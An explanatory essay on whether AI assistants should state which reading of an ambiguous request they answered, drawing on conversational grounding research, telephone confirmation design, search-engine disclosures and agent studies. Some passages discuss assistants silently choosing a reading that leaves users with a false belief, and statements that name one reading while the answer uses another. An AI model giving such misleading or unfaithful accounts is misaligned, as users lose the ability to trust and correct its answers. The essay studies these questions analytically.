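# Should AI assistants state the interpretation they assumed before answering?

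## What it means to state an interpretation

The questions people type to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often have more than one possible meaning. An assistant can choose one meaning without saying so, tell the user which one it chose, ask the user which one they meant, or answer several versions at once. Engineers who built telephone timetable services around 2000 faced much the same choice, and by then psychologists had already described how people handle it in conversation.

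The question "What is the average salary in Georgia?" could refer to the US state or the country in the Caucasus. The "average" could be the mean (total pay divided by the number of earners) or the median (the pay of the earner in the middle), and a few very high salaries will pull the mean well above the median. The user also hasn't specified a year. If there are three recent years of published figures, then with two places and two measures the user could be asking any of twelve questions. Each is a reading, meaning a specific question or task that the user's words could express. If the assistant answers for the US state when the user meant the country, it has acted on a misreading.

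*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which describes training models to state such interpretations, defines an interpretation in nearly the same way, as "a self-contained, precise reformulation of the question". It adds the useful condition that different interpretations should lead to meaningfully different answers. If the median barely changed between two years, taking the question to be about one year or the other hardly counts as two interpretations for most purposes.

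An assistant can respond to the Georgia question in four ways. Letters stand in for the figures.

| Kind of response | What the assistant would write |
|---|---|
| Silent answer | The average salary in Georgia is A. |
| Stated interpretation | Taking this as the median salary in the US state of Georgia in 2025, the figure is A. |
| Clarifying question | Do you mean the US state or the country? |
| Multi-reading answer | In the US state, the median salary in 2025 was A and the mean was B. In the country, the median was C and the mean was D. |

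The four responses partly overlap. The clarifying question settles the place but not the measure or the year, so an assistant that asks it will still have to assume something after the user replies. The multi-reading answer covers both places and both measures but assumes a year, which it states.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) studies deep research agents, which search many sources and then write a long report. It uses another language model to sort each response into one of three classes: the agent asked a clarifying question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of recognizing any ambiguity. An answer that covers several readings has no class of its own and would presumably count as stating assumptions. A silent answer, which falls in the third class, may come from a system that missed the ambiguity or from one that recognized it and didn't mention it, so "silent"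 describes only the response and implies nothing about what happened inside the model.

AI assistants usually answer without refusing or asking a clarifying question. In the question-answering tests in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), between 80 and 95 percent of responses did so. That range is best treated as an upper limit on answers that don't state the assumed interpretation, since answers that do state it would also be counted.

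### Ambiguous requests and underspecified ones

A request is ambiguous when its words support two or more distinct readings, and underspecified when it leaves out a detail the answer depends on. "Georgia" is ambiguous because it has two meanings, and the user has one of them in mind. The question is also underspecified because it doesn't give the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) illustrates the difference with a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and announces a visit to "one of my sisters". The phrase is clear, even though the listener cannot tell where the speaker is going.

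That last condition matters because every request leaves out many details. The encyclopedia's example is a person who orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked or raw. The customer expects it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's shop, and the setting makes this so clear that nobody notices the missing detail. An assistant that sees a single line of text often has no such setting to help it interpret the request.

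One way to find out whether a missing detail matters is to remove it from a complete request and see whether the task still succeeds. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with fully specified tasks for AI agents, running agents on each shortened version several times. If the agents always fail, the missing detail was critical. If the runs end in different states and some succeed, success depended on luck. If every run reaches the same successful end, the agents could infer the detail and the gap was harmless. This is a firmer test than linguistic intuition, but the result applies only to the agents tested, since another model may fail to guess a detail that they infer easily. *LHAW* also reports that vague wording such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the information outright could make the gap easier to recognize. "Georgia" can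 mislead in the same way as "the file" because it looks complete.

Pu and colleagues call a request "underspecified" only if an agent cannot fulfil it without the missing information. The Georgia question would not qualify, since an assistant can pick last year and give a good figure. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use the word far more broadly, for any question that can be interpreted in more than one way without further context, including questions with ambiguous names. The question in their title comes from a real dataset and has almost the same structure as the Georgia question. It doesn't specify which championship, what counts as rich, or when. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered Leicester City, while the dataset's official answer was Manchester City.

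Underspecified questions are common even in accuracy benchmarks. A classifier built by Huang and colleagues labelled about 16 percent of questions in one popular benchmark as underspecified and 53 percent in another. These shares are rough, because the classifier agreed with expert labels only 77 percent of the time. When the researchers had a model rewrite the questions to be fully specified, GPT-4o's score on one dataset, measured by word overlap with the official answers, rose from 34.6 to 51.8 percent. The rewriting model had access to those answers, so the gain is an upper bound. Still, a good part of the answers marked wrong on these tests seem to be correct under an interpretation the question writer didn't intend.

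### Stating a reading and hedging about the facts

An assistant that writes "this figure may be out of date" has hedged. It has told the user that the fact could be wrong, and nothing about which Georgia it had in mind. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate the two kinds of doubt. Denotational uncertainty is doubt about what the question means, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the answer once the meaning is fixed. Writing q for the question, d for a reading and a for an answer, they express the chance of giving a particular answer as

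P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) × P(d | q), summed over the readings d.

The second factor is how likely each reading is, given the words. The first is how likely the answer is, given the reading.

An overall confidence level doesn't show whether an assistant doubts its interpretation or its answer. Suppose the assistant is 60 percent sure that the user means the US state, and 95 percent sure of its salary figure for that state. If it answers for the state, the user has a 0.6 × 0.95, or 57 percent, chance of getting the right answer. Now suppose it is 95 percent sure of the state and only 60 percent sure of the figure. The chance is again 57 percent, so "I'm a little over half sure" describes both cases equally well.

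Users need different help depending on whether the assistant is unsure which place they meant or unsure of the figure. If the doubt is about the place, the words "in the US state" are enough, because the user knows which place they meant and can either trust the figure at 95 percent or discard it. If the doubt is about the figure, naming the state changes almost nothing, and the user needs a source to check. Stating an interpretation works because the user is the one person who can settle what they meant without effort. A hedge about the facts usually leaves users with a question they asked because they couldn't settle it themselves.

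A model may also fail to hedge when the reading is in doubt. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the uncertainty of Google's Gemma-3-12b model and found it lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the model simply got wrong. The model would commit to an arbitrary reading and answer with apparent confidence. Methods that sample the model several times and treat agreement as confidence fail for the same reason, since the answers will agree if the model picks the US state every time. Cole and colleagues had found repeated sampling the most reliable guide of those they tried, particularly on ambiguous questions. But their prompts led the model to write out an interpretation before answering, which may have let its readings vary from sample to sample. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) goes further and argues for measuring ambiguity from the set of possible readings, because answers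 also reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

The same distinction helps determine when to ask. *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) argues that a system should look for cases where it is uncertain about the user's intent but not about its own knowledge. If an assistant has no salary data for either Georgia, asking which one the user meant won't help it answer.

### How people establish that they have understood each other

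In AI, "grounding" often means tying an answer to source documents, but psychologists use the word for the process by which two parties establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand. The standard account is Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), which draws its examples from a large body of secretly recorded British conversations. In this account, asking a question takes two phases, so a speaker has not asked one merely by uttering the right sentence at the right time. In the presentation phase, the speaker puts an utterance forward. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the exchange is complete when both believe that the partner has "understood what the contributor meant to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

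Clark and Schaefer list five types of evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest: continuing to pay attention, starting on the relevant next contribution, acknowledging with a nod or an "uh huh", demonstrating understanding (for instance, by paraphrasing), and repeating the speaker's words verbatim. How much evidence a speaker wants depends on what is at stake. Clark and Brennan (1991) report in *Grounding in Communication* that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the phone number back more than 70 percent of the time. By the same logic, a user settling an idle argument about Georgia needs less evidence than one negotiating a job offer in Tbilisi.

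The ranking needs an adjustment for ambiguous words. Repeating "12345" verbatim is excellent proof that the listener heard it, but repeating "Georgia" doesn't show whether the listener means the state or the country. An assistant that opens with "The average salary in Georgia is" has repeated the ambiguous word, and only a paraphrase such as "the median in the US state" shows which meaning it assumed. *Conversational Grounding* (Mohapatra, Hassan and colleagues, 2024), a later work on dialogue systems, also ranks repetition highest. It grades information as firmly established when the listener repeats it, moderately so when the listener says "okay" or uses it, and weakly when the listener just moves on. This scale suits facts passed from one person to another better than it suits words with two meanings.

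The second item on Clark and Schaefer's list, the relevant next contribution, matters most for assistants because an answer is one. One speaker in the recordings asks how far it is from Huddersfield to Coventry, and the other says about a hundred miles. Without stating an interpretation, the reply shows that the second speaker passed up the chance to ask for a repeat, recognized the utterance as a question, and took it to be about distance. In another exchange, a man asks "how much does Norman get off" and is told that it is only Friday and Monday. Clark and Schaefer point out that a reply of six hundred pounds a month would have exposed a misunderstanding at once.

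An answer can also reveal a real misreading. Someone in the recordings asks who evaluates the property, and the partner names the surveyor for the building society. The questioner replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market", and the two abandon the first answer and start again. The questioner could recognize the misreading from the answer alone, although the partner had not stated an interpretation beforehand.

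An answer can show which interpretation the assistant assumed, even if the assistant doesn't state it, when the possible interpretations lead to visibly different kinds of answer. Days off and pounds a month are different kinds of answer, and dollars and lari nearly are. A user who sees a salary in lari, the currency of the country of Georgia, can tell which Georgia it describes as easily as if the assistant had said so. But the user can't tell whether the salary is a mean or a median, because the two differ only in the number, and a user who knew roughly what each should be would not have needed to ask.

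According to Clark and Schaefer, two people can tell that a question was understood only afterward, when the questioner doesn't object to the answer. That is a fair test between two people in a room. But a user who reads a salary figure and closes the window hasn't objected either, and may have left satisfied or misled.

### What understanding costs, and who pays

People rarely phrase a question as exactly as they could. Clark and Brennan explain this by the principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that participants try to minimize their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. A rough utterance followed by a quick repair often takes less total effort than a perfect utterance. Sometimes the speaker does not know enough about the listener to design a perfect one. On this view, the user who types seven vague words about Georgia has made no mistake and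 expects the assistant to do part of the work, as people expect of each other.

Which parts of a conversation take effort depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of effort, which they call costs. Among other things, the speaker has to formulate and produce an utterance, the addressee has to receive and understand it, and both share the work of changing speakers and repairing mistakes. In one experiment they describe, tutors taught students to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, a tutor would mention the little blue plastic cap, wait for the student to confirm having found it, and only then say where it went. Over a keyboard, tutors named the part and gave the instruction in a single message. Typing is slow and handing over the turn takes effort, so people put more into each turn. Clark and Brennan argue that this makes misunderstandings more likely and harder to repair.

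For the user, a chat with an assistant resembles the keyboard condition, because the user types, waits and reads. Producing text takes the assistant almost no effort, so minimizing joint effort, as the principle requires, mostly means minimizing the user's. A clarifying question adds a change of turn, a stated interpretation adds a clause to read, and a multi-reading answer adds several more lines. An answer that leaves the interpretation unstated adds no work unless it rests on a misreading, in which case the user has to correct the misunderstanding or ends up acting on the wrong number. If anything, the keyboard experiment favours putting the interpretation and the answer into one message, though it compared human tutors and doesn't show whether the students read every word.

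The tradeoff between asking and guessing changes when an agent works for a long time. Pu and colleagues list interruption, delay and lost trust as drawbacks of asking a person who has turned to other work. A wrong guess also does more harm, since the agent may build an hour of work on it.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone dialogue systems turned these ideas into two techniques, because speech recognition was so error-prone that a system could not trust what it had heard. Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied Dutch train timetable services and give a line for each. Explicit confirmation asks the caller outright whether the system has understood correctly: "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" Implicit confirmation repeats what the system understood while moving on to the next matter: "When do you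 want to travel to Amsterdam?" (They call both "verification".)

The explicit form adds an extra turn every time, which callers may find annoying. The implicit form adds none when the system is right. When the system is wrong, the caller has to reject an assumption in the question as well as answer it, and Krahmer and colleagues note that callers become confused. Some errors occurred because the services silently defaulted to same-day travel for every caller, not because they misheard. An assistant's choice of year is the same sort of silent default.

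Stating an interpretation resembles implicit confirmation. Both show the user how the system understood the request and then carry on, leaving the user to object. Correcting an assistant may be harder, though. The timetable system had just asked the caller something, so the caller was about to speak anyway, whereas the assistant has already answered and the user has to start a new turn unprompted. Explicit confirmation resembles a clarifying question, except that it proposes one reading and asks for a yes or no, while a clarifying question can be open-ended.

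Skantze, in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, suggests that the choice of technique should depend on the system's confidence in its interpretation, how serious a failure would be, and how much feedback the user needs at that moment. He also distinguishes non-understanding, where the listener knows they haven't settled on a single interpretation, from misunderstanding, where the listener believes a wrong one. A system can ask about a non-understanding, but it has no reason to ask about a misunderstanding, which it can expose only by saying what it took the user to mean.

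### Four positions

Some people want the assistant to answer and briefly state the interpretation it assumed, so that the user can catch a misreading. Others want it to answer without stating one, because the most likely interpretation is usually right and repeatedly announcing it buries the answer in qualifications. A third group wants the assistant to ask first, because answering the wrong question wastes everyone's time. A fourth wants it to answer under several interpretations when there are few of them and the answers are short, so that the user doesn't have to rely on a guess or answer a clarifying question.

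Few people favor any one of these policies for every request, and developers mix them, as OpenAI does with a rule for its models on stating assumptions. Much of the disagreement is about facts that can be measured. The case for stating depends most on the detection rate, which is the share of misreadings that users notice. If users read past a wrong assumption printed above the answer, stating it protects them very little and asking first looks better. The case for silence depends on how much length a statement adds and whether users trust an assistant less for making it. Every policy except silence also requires the model to recognize that a request has more than one reading. A statement helps only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the reading that produced the answer. An assistant that announces the median and reports the mean leaves the user worse off than if it had not stated its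 interpretation. Whether training can produce faithful statements, and whether anyone can check that it has, can also be measured.

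## The case for stating the interpretation

If a user asks about salaries in Georgia, the assistant can write "taking this as the median in the US state" before the figure. Those nine words take a user who meant the state a second or two to read, and they let a user who meant the country reply "no, the country" at once, without having to work out why the figure looks odd. A clarifying question would have delayed both users. The argument is good but modest, because anyone who knows that there are two Georgias could have typed "the country of Georgia" in the first place.

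The case for stating the interpretation is stronger when users don't know that there is a choice to make. In *Stop Asking AI for Answers*, an essay on using AI at work, Kowal points out that advice to write more precise prompts is little use to these users, because anyone who could list every way of reading a question about their data would probably not need an AI to analyse it. Kowal calls the danger the "Precise Misread", in which the AI picks an interpretation without saying so and then answers so rigorously that the user never suspects another interpretation would have led to a different answer.

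Kowal once gave Claude the same draft article and checklist in two separate chats. In one, Claude said the draft wasn't ready, and in the other it said to publish. Kowal attributes this to Claude interpreting checklist items such as "is there dry humour?" differently each time. That may be right, but a model can also reach different verdicts under the same interpretation, so the anecdote doesn't settle much. Kowal's remedy is for the AI to ask questions first. The essay also draws on an experiment that isolates the effect of interpretation far better.

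### One question, 150 agents

In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the same data and the same question: "Did daily trading volume change over time?" The data covered every trade from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. Each agent worked alone, chose a measure of volume, wrote its own code and reported an average yearly change.

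Ninety agents added up the dollar value of the trades and found that volume grew by about 6.1 percent a year. The other sixty counted shares and found that it fell by about 4.6 percent a year. Agents within each group agreed almost exactly. The middle half of the estimates spanned 0.25 percentage points among those counting dollars and 0.11 among those counting shares.

Both answers are correct. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, and Gao and Xiao note that SPY's price roughly doubled over the period. If the number of shares traded falls by a third while the price doubles, the dollar value rises by a third (2/3 × 2 = 4/3). Which answer someone needs depends on whether they want to know how much money changes hands or how many shares.

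The agents agreed much more closely when the question defined its terms. Another question asked about the quoted spread and defined it as the difference between the best ask and the best bid price. All 150 agents found that the spread had narrowed, and the middle half of their estimates lay within 0.43 percentage points of each other. So the agents split over volume mostly because the question didn't define "volume".

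The answer a user gets also depends on the product. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 split evenly between dollars and shares, while 80 percent of those running Claude Opus 4.6 chose dollars. In a follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), Gao and Xiao put the same question to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models, and 34 of them counted shares. Kowal also suggests running an analysis five times and looking for places where the answers split. At the Claude agents' overall rate, five runs would produce both measures about 91 percent of the time. Five Codex runs would produce both only about 13 percent of the time, so the user would usually see five matching answers and feel reassured. If the answer included the words "counting shares", a user who read them would learn of the choice on the first run.

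The agents also didn't seem to have good grounds for their choices. Gao and Xiao later showed them the five top-rated reports, of which two used dollars, two used shares and one used the number of trades. Only 14 of the 150 agents kept their original measure. Most of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and most of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attributed this to imitation. If an agent gives up its interpretation that easily, users have little reason to think the original choice was a considered judgment of what they meant.

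The experiment shows how much a user could lose if an assistant passed on only the headline figure. It doesn't show that agents hide their interpretations. The instructions told each agent to propose a measure, explain it and give the formula, so the reports stated what the agents had counted. The experiment also had no human readers, and a finance specialist would probably have asked "dollars or shares?" without prompting.

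For everyone else, the wording of the statement matters. "Counted in dollars, trading volume grew by about 6 percent a year" is accurate and short, but a reader who has never thought about share counts may take the first three words as a technicality. Adding "though the number of shares traded fell" makes clear that counting shares instead would reverse the answer. This requires another clause and a second calculation, and it brings the response closer to one that answers under several interpretations.

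### Answers that presume common ground

Common ground is the set of beliefs and assumptions that two people in a conversation share and rely on. If assistants regularly checked it, they would have less need to state their interpretation, but two studies led by Omar Shaikh of Stanford University found that language models rarely check it.

For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, online English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write its own version. They then used GPT-4 to check the human and machine messages for three signs of grounding: clarifying questions, follow-up questions and plain acknowledgements such as "I see". The machine messages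 were on average 77.5 percent less likely to contain one. Teachers asked for clarification in 3.8 percent of their messages, while GPT-3.5 did so in 0.6 percent of the messages it wrote in their place.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but Shaikh and colleagues also looked for a cause, and that part of their study is more relevant today. Developers commonly finish training a model by steering it toward responses that raters prefer. When the researchers did this to a small open model, its grounding matched the human pattern less and less as training went on. Questions appeared in 18.4 percent of the rejected responses in the training data but only 13.8 percent of the preferred ones, so the training rewarded answering without asking.

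Telling GPT-3.5 to check more often raised its follow-up questions in the emotional support chats from 11 to 42 percent of messages, well past the human rate of 28 percent, but they still mostly came in different places from the human ones. An instruction to "always state your assumptions" could easily fail in the same way, producing many statements with little relation to where users need them.

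The later study, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), used real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users shared in return for free access to OpenAI's models, and from logs of Microsoft's Bing Chat. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample of 108 messages.

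The best-known result, that the models were three times less likely than humans to ask for clarification, is weaker than it sounds because it compares the models with human users. Users sought clarification in 6 percent of their turns and the models in 2 percent, but the people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ also did so in 2 percent of theirs.

Users of the AI systems spent roughly 23 percent of their turns correcting the assistant or rewording a request, compared with about 7 percent for users talking to a human assistant. Not all of these turns followed a misreading, since people also reword a request when the answer is merely poor, and the three collections contain somewhat different tasks. In WildChat, 12 percent of conversations began with such a turn, and in those conversations the chance that the next user turn would be another rose to 30 percent. This persistence favours making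 a misreading visible in the first response, although some requests may just be hard enough to go wrong repeatedly.

Shaikh and colleagues also labelled 45 percent of the AI systems' turns as giving more than the user had reasonably asked for, compared with 5 percent of the human assistants' turns. They treat this as a way of coping with uncertainty about what the user wants. If they are right, AI assistants already write many extra words because of that uncertainty, and a nine-word statement of the interpretation might replace some of them.

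The models often used one type of grounding, repeating the request back, as in "I can help you write a story." The researchers warn that this gives a false sense of understanding. Repeating the word "Georgia" has the same flaw.

The team built a test of 1,740 real opening requests from the WildChat data. They trained a model to predict, from the request alone, whether the user would go on to correct, clarify or follow up, and kept the requests where its predictions were most confident and also right. Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the expected initiative on only about 2 percent of the requests that seemed to need it. On the others, they correctly took no initiative 96 percent of the time. The predictor was only modestly better than chance overall, so its sorting of requests is debatable, but 2 percent is very low however the requests are sorted.

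Neither study has a separate category for stated interpretations. Together they show that models of that period tended to presume common ground, but not whether stating an interpretation would have been a better remedy than asking a question. Newer evidence also suggests this tendency, including the finding in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models mostly answer outright. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) assumes that AI models lack the interaction patterns that build common ground, but it reports results only for GPT-4.1.

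### Products that already show their interpretation

Some software has stated its interpretations for well over a decade. Wolfram|Alpha, a website that computes answers to typed questions, puts a box labelled "Input interpretation" above its results. In an example from Encyclopedia.pub, Wolfram|Alpha restates a question about how old Queen Elizabeth II was in 1974 as "age | of Queen Elizabeth II (royalty) | in 1974". The answers can state assumptions too. In a sample from Wolfram|Alpha's documentation for developers, the query "population of france", which doesn't specify a year, returns 64.1 million people, followed by "2014 estimate" in brackets.

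When a word has several meanings, Wolfram|Alpha picks one and says so in a line beginning "Assuming", with the alternatives beside it. A Wolfram|Alpha (2010) blog post gives the example of "Washington", which could be a city, a state, a surname, a given name or a particular person. Users in the United States get the capital by default, followed by other cities ranked by population, distance and general popularity, while the default for users in the United Kingdom is a place closer to them.

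Users can report a bad default more easily when they can see it. Until June 2009, Wolfram|Alpha interpreted the word "blog" as b log(x), or b times the logarithm of x. Users sent feedback, and the site's *A Blog Is Now a Blog* (2009) announced that the English word had become the default, with the mathematical meaning still available.

Search engines do something similar with spelling. Google used to show results for whatever the user had typed and offer a correction under the words "Did you mean". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Enhanced "Did You Mean" Now Default* (2009), Google had said that people ignored the link even in red. The following year, as Los Angeles Times' *Google steps up Search with localized suggestions, auto-correct* (2010) reported, Google began showing the corrected results straight away when it was highly certain of a misspelling, and kept the link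 for less certain cases. A reply in a Firefox support thread, *Google no longer showing "search instead for"*, gives the wording for a search with a typing error:

- Showing results for eggplant pepper dip
- Search instead for eggplant peeper dip

"Did you mean" resembles a clarifying question that comes with an answer to the literal request, while "Showing results for" is a stated interpretation. A user who ignores the message gets results about peepers with the older design, but with the newer one gets results about peppers, which is almost certainly what they wanted. Stating the interpretation therefore helps inattentive users when the system's guess is usually right, but does little for them when the guess is wrong. At least one person valued these messages, since the support thread opens with a user asking where they had gone.

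In each of these designs, the statement is a short phrase that names the interpretation and omits the reasoning behind it. It appears in a fixed place above the results, so regular users know where to look. Users can switch to the alternative with one click instead of composing a correction. Older disclosures often lacked these features. AltaVista, a 1990s search engine, showed the query it had actually run, but users had to hunt for it. Yahoo put its notice at the bottom of the page.

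Google is inconsistent about showing its assumptions. It puts spelling corrections at the top, but according to its help page, the location it assumed, which may be only an estimate of where the user is, appears in a panel called "About this result". To see it, the user has to open a menu beside an individual result and scroll down. Few people looking for a bakery are likely to do that, although assuming the wrong city would harm their results more than a misspelling would.

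Chat assistants can fairly easily copy the brevity and fixed position of Wolfram|Alpha's statement. Clickable alternatives take more work, because the developer has to build buttons and the model has to supply the alternatives. Making the statement accurate is harder still. In Wolfram|Alpha, each listed alternative carries a code that reruns the query with that meaning, which ties the label to the computation. A language model's statement is more generated text, and nothing in the format ensures that it matches the interpretation behind the answer.

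### When silence misleads

Search engines also prompted an early version of the argument from honesty. In Search Engine Land's *Disclosing When Queries Are Autocorrected*, Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered the search industry, discussed a case in which Google seemed to be searching for "opera labs" when the user had typed "oper labs". He had no objection to the change "as long as you know the search has changed". Google's page didn't disclose what it had done, so even Sullivan had to compare the number of results from different searches and guess. Yahoo's notice, though poorly placed, had helped a site owner understand that he had vanished from Yahoo's results because an automatic spelling change had replaced his search.

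People take an assistant's reply as an answer to the question they had in mind. Suppose someone wants to know whether more shares are changing hands, asks about trading volume, and is told that it grew by 6 percent a year. If that figure is in dollars and the number of shares traded fell, the reply is accurate but leaves the user with a false belief. An assistant that had noticed both meanings could have prevented this by adding "in dollars". An honest human adviser who knew that the two measures had moved in opposite directions would say so, and most clients would feel misled if they later learned that the adviser had known and kept quiet.

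The argument is weaker when the model never detected a second meaning. The user ends up with the same false belief, but it seems inaccurate to call an oversight dishonest.

The argument for stating the interpretation needs a limit, because every answer rests on many assumptions. A reply about average salaries in Georgia assumes that the user wants pay before tax, in today's currency, for people in legal employment. Listing every such assumption would make the answer tedious without making it more honest. An assumption is worth considering for a statement only if a different one would change the answer and the user might plausibly have meant that instead.

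The trading study suggests that an assistant would need to state only a few of its choices. Gao and Xiao recorded about 30 methodological choices for each agent, including the trading hours, the treatment of outliers and the type of regression. The choice between measuring volume in dollars or in shares accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the volume estimates. An assistant could state that choice, leave the others in the code and still warn the user about the source of nearly all the variation.

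A choice can explain most of the variation between answers and still not be worth mentioning. For the quoted spread, 88 percent of the differences between agents came from whether they fitted the trend to the raw values or to their logarithms. But the estimates barely differed, and every agent found a decline, so the choice is irrelevant to a user who wants to know whether trading became cheaper. An assistant should decide whether to mention a choice by how much it changes the answer, given what the user is likely to do with it.

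Human experts don't apply this test reliably either. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao had AI agents list the defensible alternatives to the analytical choices in ten published studies. The lists covered 10 to 28 decisions per study, of which the agents judged four to eight important enough to vary systematically. In one study, the published conclusion held in 58 percent of the analyses that used the study's original definition of the outcome and in 2 percent of those that used an alternative. The ten published studies mostly didn't mention the choices with the most power to overturn their conclusions.

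The agents spent a median of about three hours and $56 per study finding those choices, because the only sure way to learn whether an assumption changes an answer is to work out the answer both ways. That takes one more line of code for trading volume, or looking up a second figure for a salary. When the alternative would take another day of research, an assistant has to estimate whether the answer would change, and it may leave out an assumption that the user needed to see.

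## The case for answering without a statement

Someone in Atlanta who asks for the average salary in Georgia almost certainly means the US state. If the assistant begins "taking this as the median in the US state", the user already knows most of it. People who oppose such statements think most requests are like this one, in that nearly everyone who types the words means the same thing and the assistant usually guesses it. They add that users who meant something else can often tell from the answer, so the statement mainly delays it. If the output goes to a computer program, an extra sentence can also make the program fail.

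### How often one reading dominates

Researchers who counted ambiguous questions in different ways got very different results. *A²Search* (2025) sampled answers from AI search models and looked for questions where more than one answer had enough evidence behind it. The share ranged from 7 percent in one benchmark to 19.7 percent in another, and was 12.7 percent in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. AmbigQA is a dataset that takes its questions from the same collection. According to *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), its annotators marked 47.3 percent of the training questions and 58.5 percent of the development questions as ambiguous, and found about three readings for each ambiguous question. The annotators were looking for other readings, while *A²Search* could find only those that its models happened to answer.

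Chat requests seem to be even less specific. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o labelled more than 75 percent of 500 WildChat requests as underspecified. These labels come from one model, and the labelling prompt counted a request as underspecified if it lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer, which is true of many requests for advice or a piece of writing.

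These counts don't refute the view that one reading usually dominates, though they appear to weigh against it. A question can have three readings even when 95 percent of the people who ask it mean the same one. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the people who typed the questions what they meant, and none of these studies did. The central premise is therefore plausible but unproven for everyday factual questions, and doubtful for questions like the one about trading volume, over which Gao and Xiao's Claude agents split. Nearly all the Codex agents counted shares, but agreement among models wouldn't settle the matter either, because users may favour another reading.

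### Wording that shows the reading

An assistant can include its interpretation in the answer instead of stating it first. "The median salary in the US state of Georgia is A" is only four words longer than "The average salary in Georgia is A", and it specifies both the place and the measure. This is the best reply to the worry that answering without a statement hides misreadings. People who give this reply concede part of the case for stating, since the user does learn which interpretation the assistant chose. But the user doesn't learn that the assistant had others to choose from.

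Leaving out the alternatives does no harm when the user already knows them. Anyone who meant the country will know from "US state" that the answer is for the wrong place. The omission matters more for "median", which a user may take for a technicality, like "in dollars" in the trading example. Nothing in the sentence suggests that the other measure would give a higher figure.

The technique also works only in answers that contain prose. Suppose a user asks the assistant to clean up a spreadsheet, and the assistant takes that to include deleting every row with a blank cell. The returned file doesn't show that rows were deleted. To find out, the user would have to compare it with the original, or the assistant would have to mention the deletion separately.

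The case for leaving out the statement is clearest when a program will read the output. A program that expects a salary as a bare number may crash if it receives a sentence about medians, or it may store the sentence as the salary. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of 304 prompts for which a very short response is enough. For 118 of them, the ideal response is only a line of code or a single command, without even formatting marks around it.

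In a script, the assistant can still state its interpretation in a comment, which the computer skips and a person who opens the file later can read. JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, doesn't allow comments, so the developer would have to provide a separate field for assumptions. Without that field, the assistant should return only the data the program is designed to accept.

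### Restating a request and naming a choice

Much of the irritation with long answers concerns sentences such as "You'd like to know the average salary in Georgia," which restates the request without settling which Georgia is meant. "I've used the median for the US state" is about as long but rules out other readings of both "average" and "Georgia." If a sentence would be equally true under every reading of the request, the assistant can delete it without losing information the user needs.

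Borisov and colleagues group restating the prompt with generic caveats and openings like "Great question!" They score a response by the number of characters it uses beyond the shortest sufficient answer, so for "What is the capital of Australia?" everything after "Canberra" counts as excess. A nine-word statement would add about 40 characters. But the benchmark's factual questions and coding tasks are each meant to have one accepted intent, so there would be no real choice to state. The Georgia question couldn't be included, because it has no shortest sufficient answer until someone decides which Georgia and which average is meant.

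YapBench also includes 60 inputs with almost no content, such as "fix this" with nothing attached. The ideal response to most of these is a short request for clarification. So even a benchmark devoted to brevity doesn't treat a silent guess as ideal when a request has too little information to interpret.

Human raters may not be told to distinguish useful statements from empty ones either. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgments of AI answers, raters should call an answer verbose if, for example, it says "yes", restates the question as an answer and then explains itself. The label applies whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". The scale measures only length and doesn't treat verbosity as a fault in itself, but a developer who used it to reward short answers would discourage useful statements along with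 empty ones.

### What a statement costs in length

Adults read roughly four words a second, so nine words take a little over two seconds. The assistant also has to generate them, which delays the answer slightly. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured the effect of such delays in 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Heavy load on the companies running the models sometimes caused delays unrelated to the content of the answers. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, with most of the loss in the longest fifth of waits. Longer waits had no detectable effect on the votes.

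A nine-word statement adds about 4.5 percent to the length of a 200-word answer. If the wait grew in proportion, follow-up questions would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point, based on Chen and colleagues' result. The statement would lengthen a one-line answer by a much larger fraction, but one-line answers arrive quickly and are unlikely to be among the slowest fifth. Delay therefore looks like a very weak reason to omit the statement, at least in chat.

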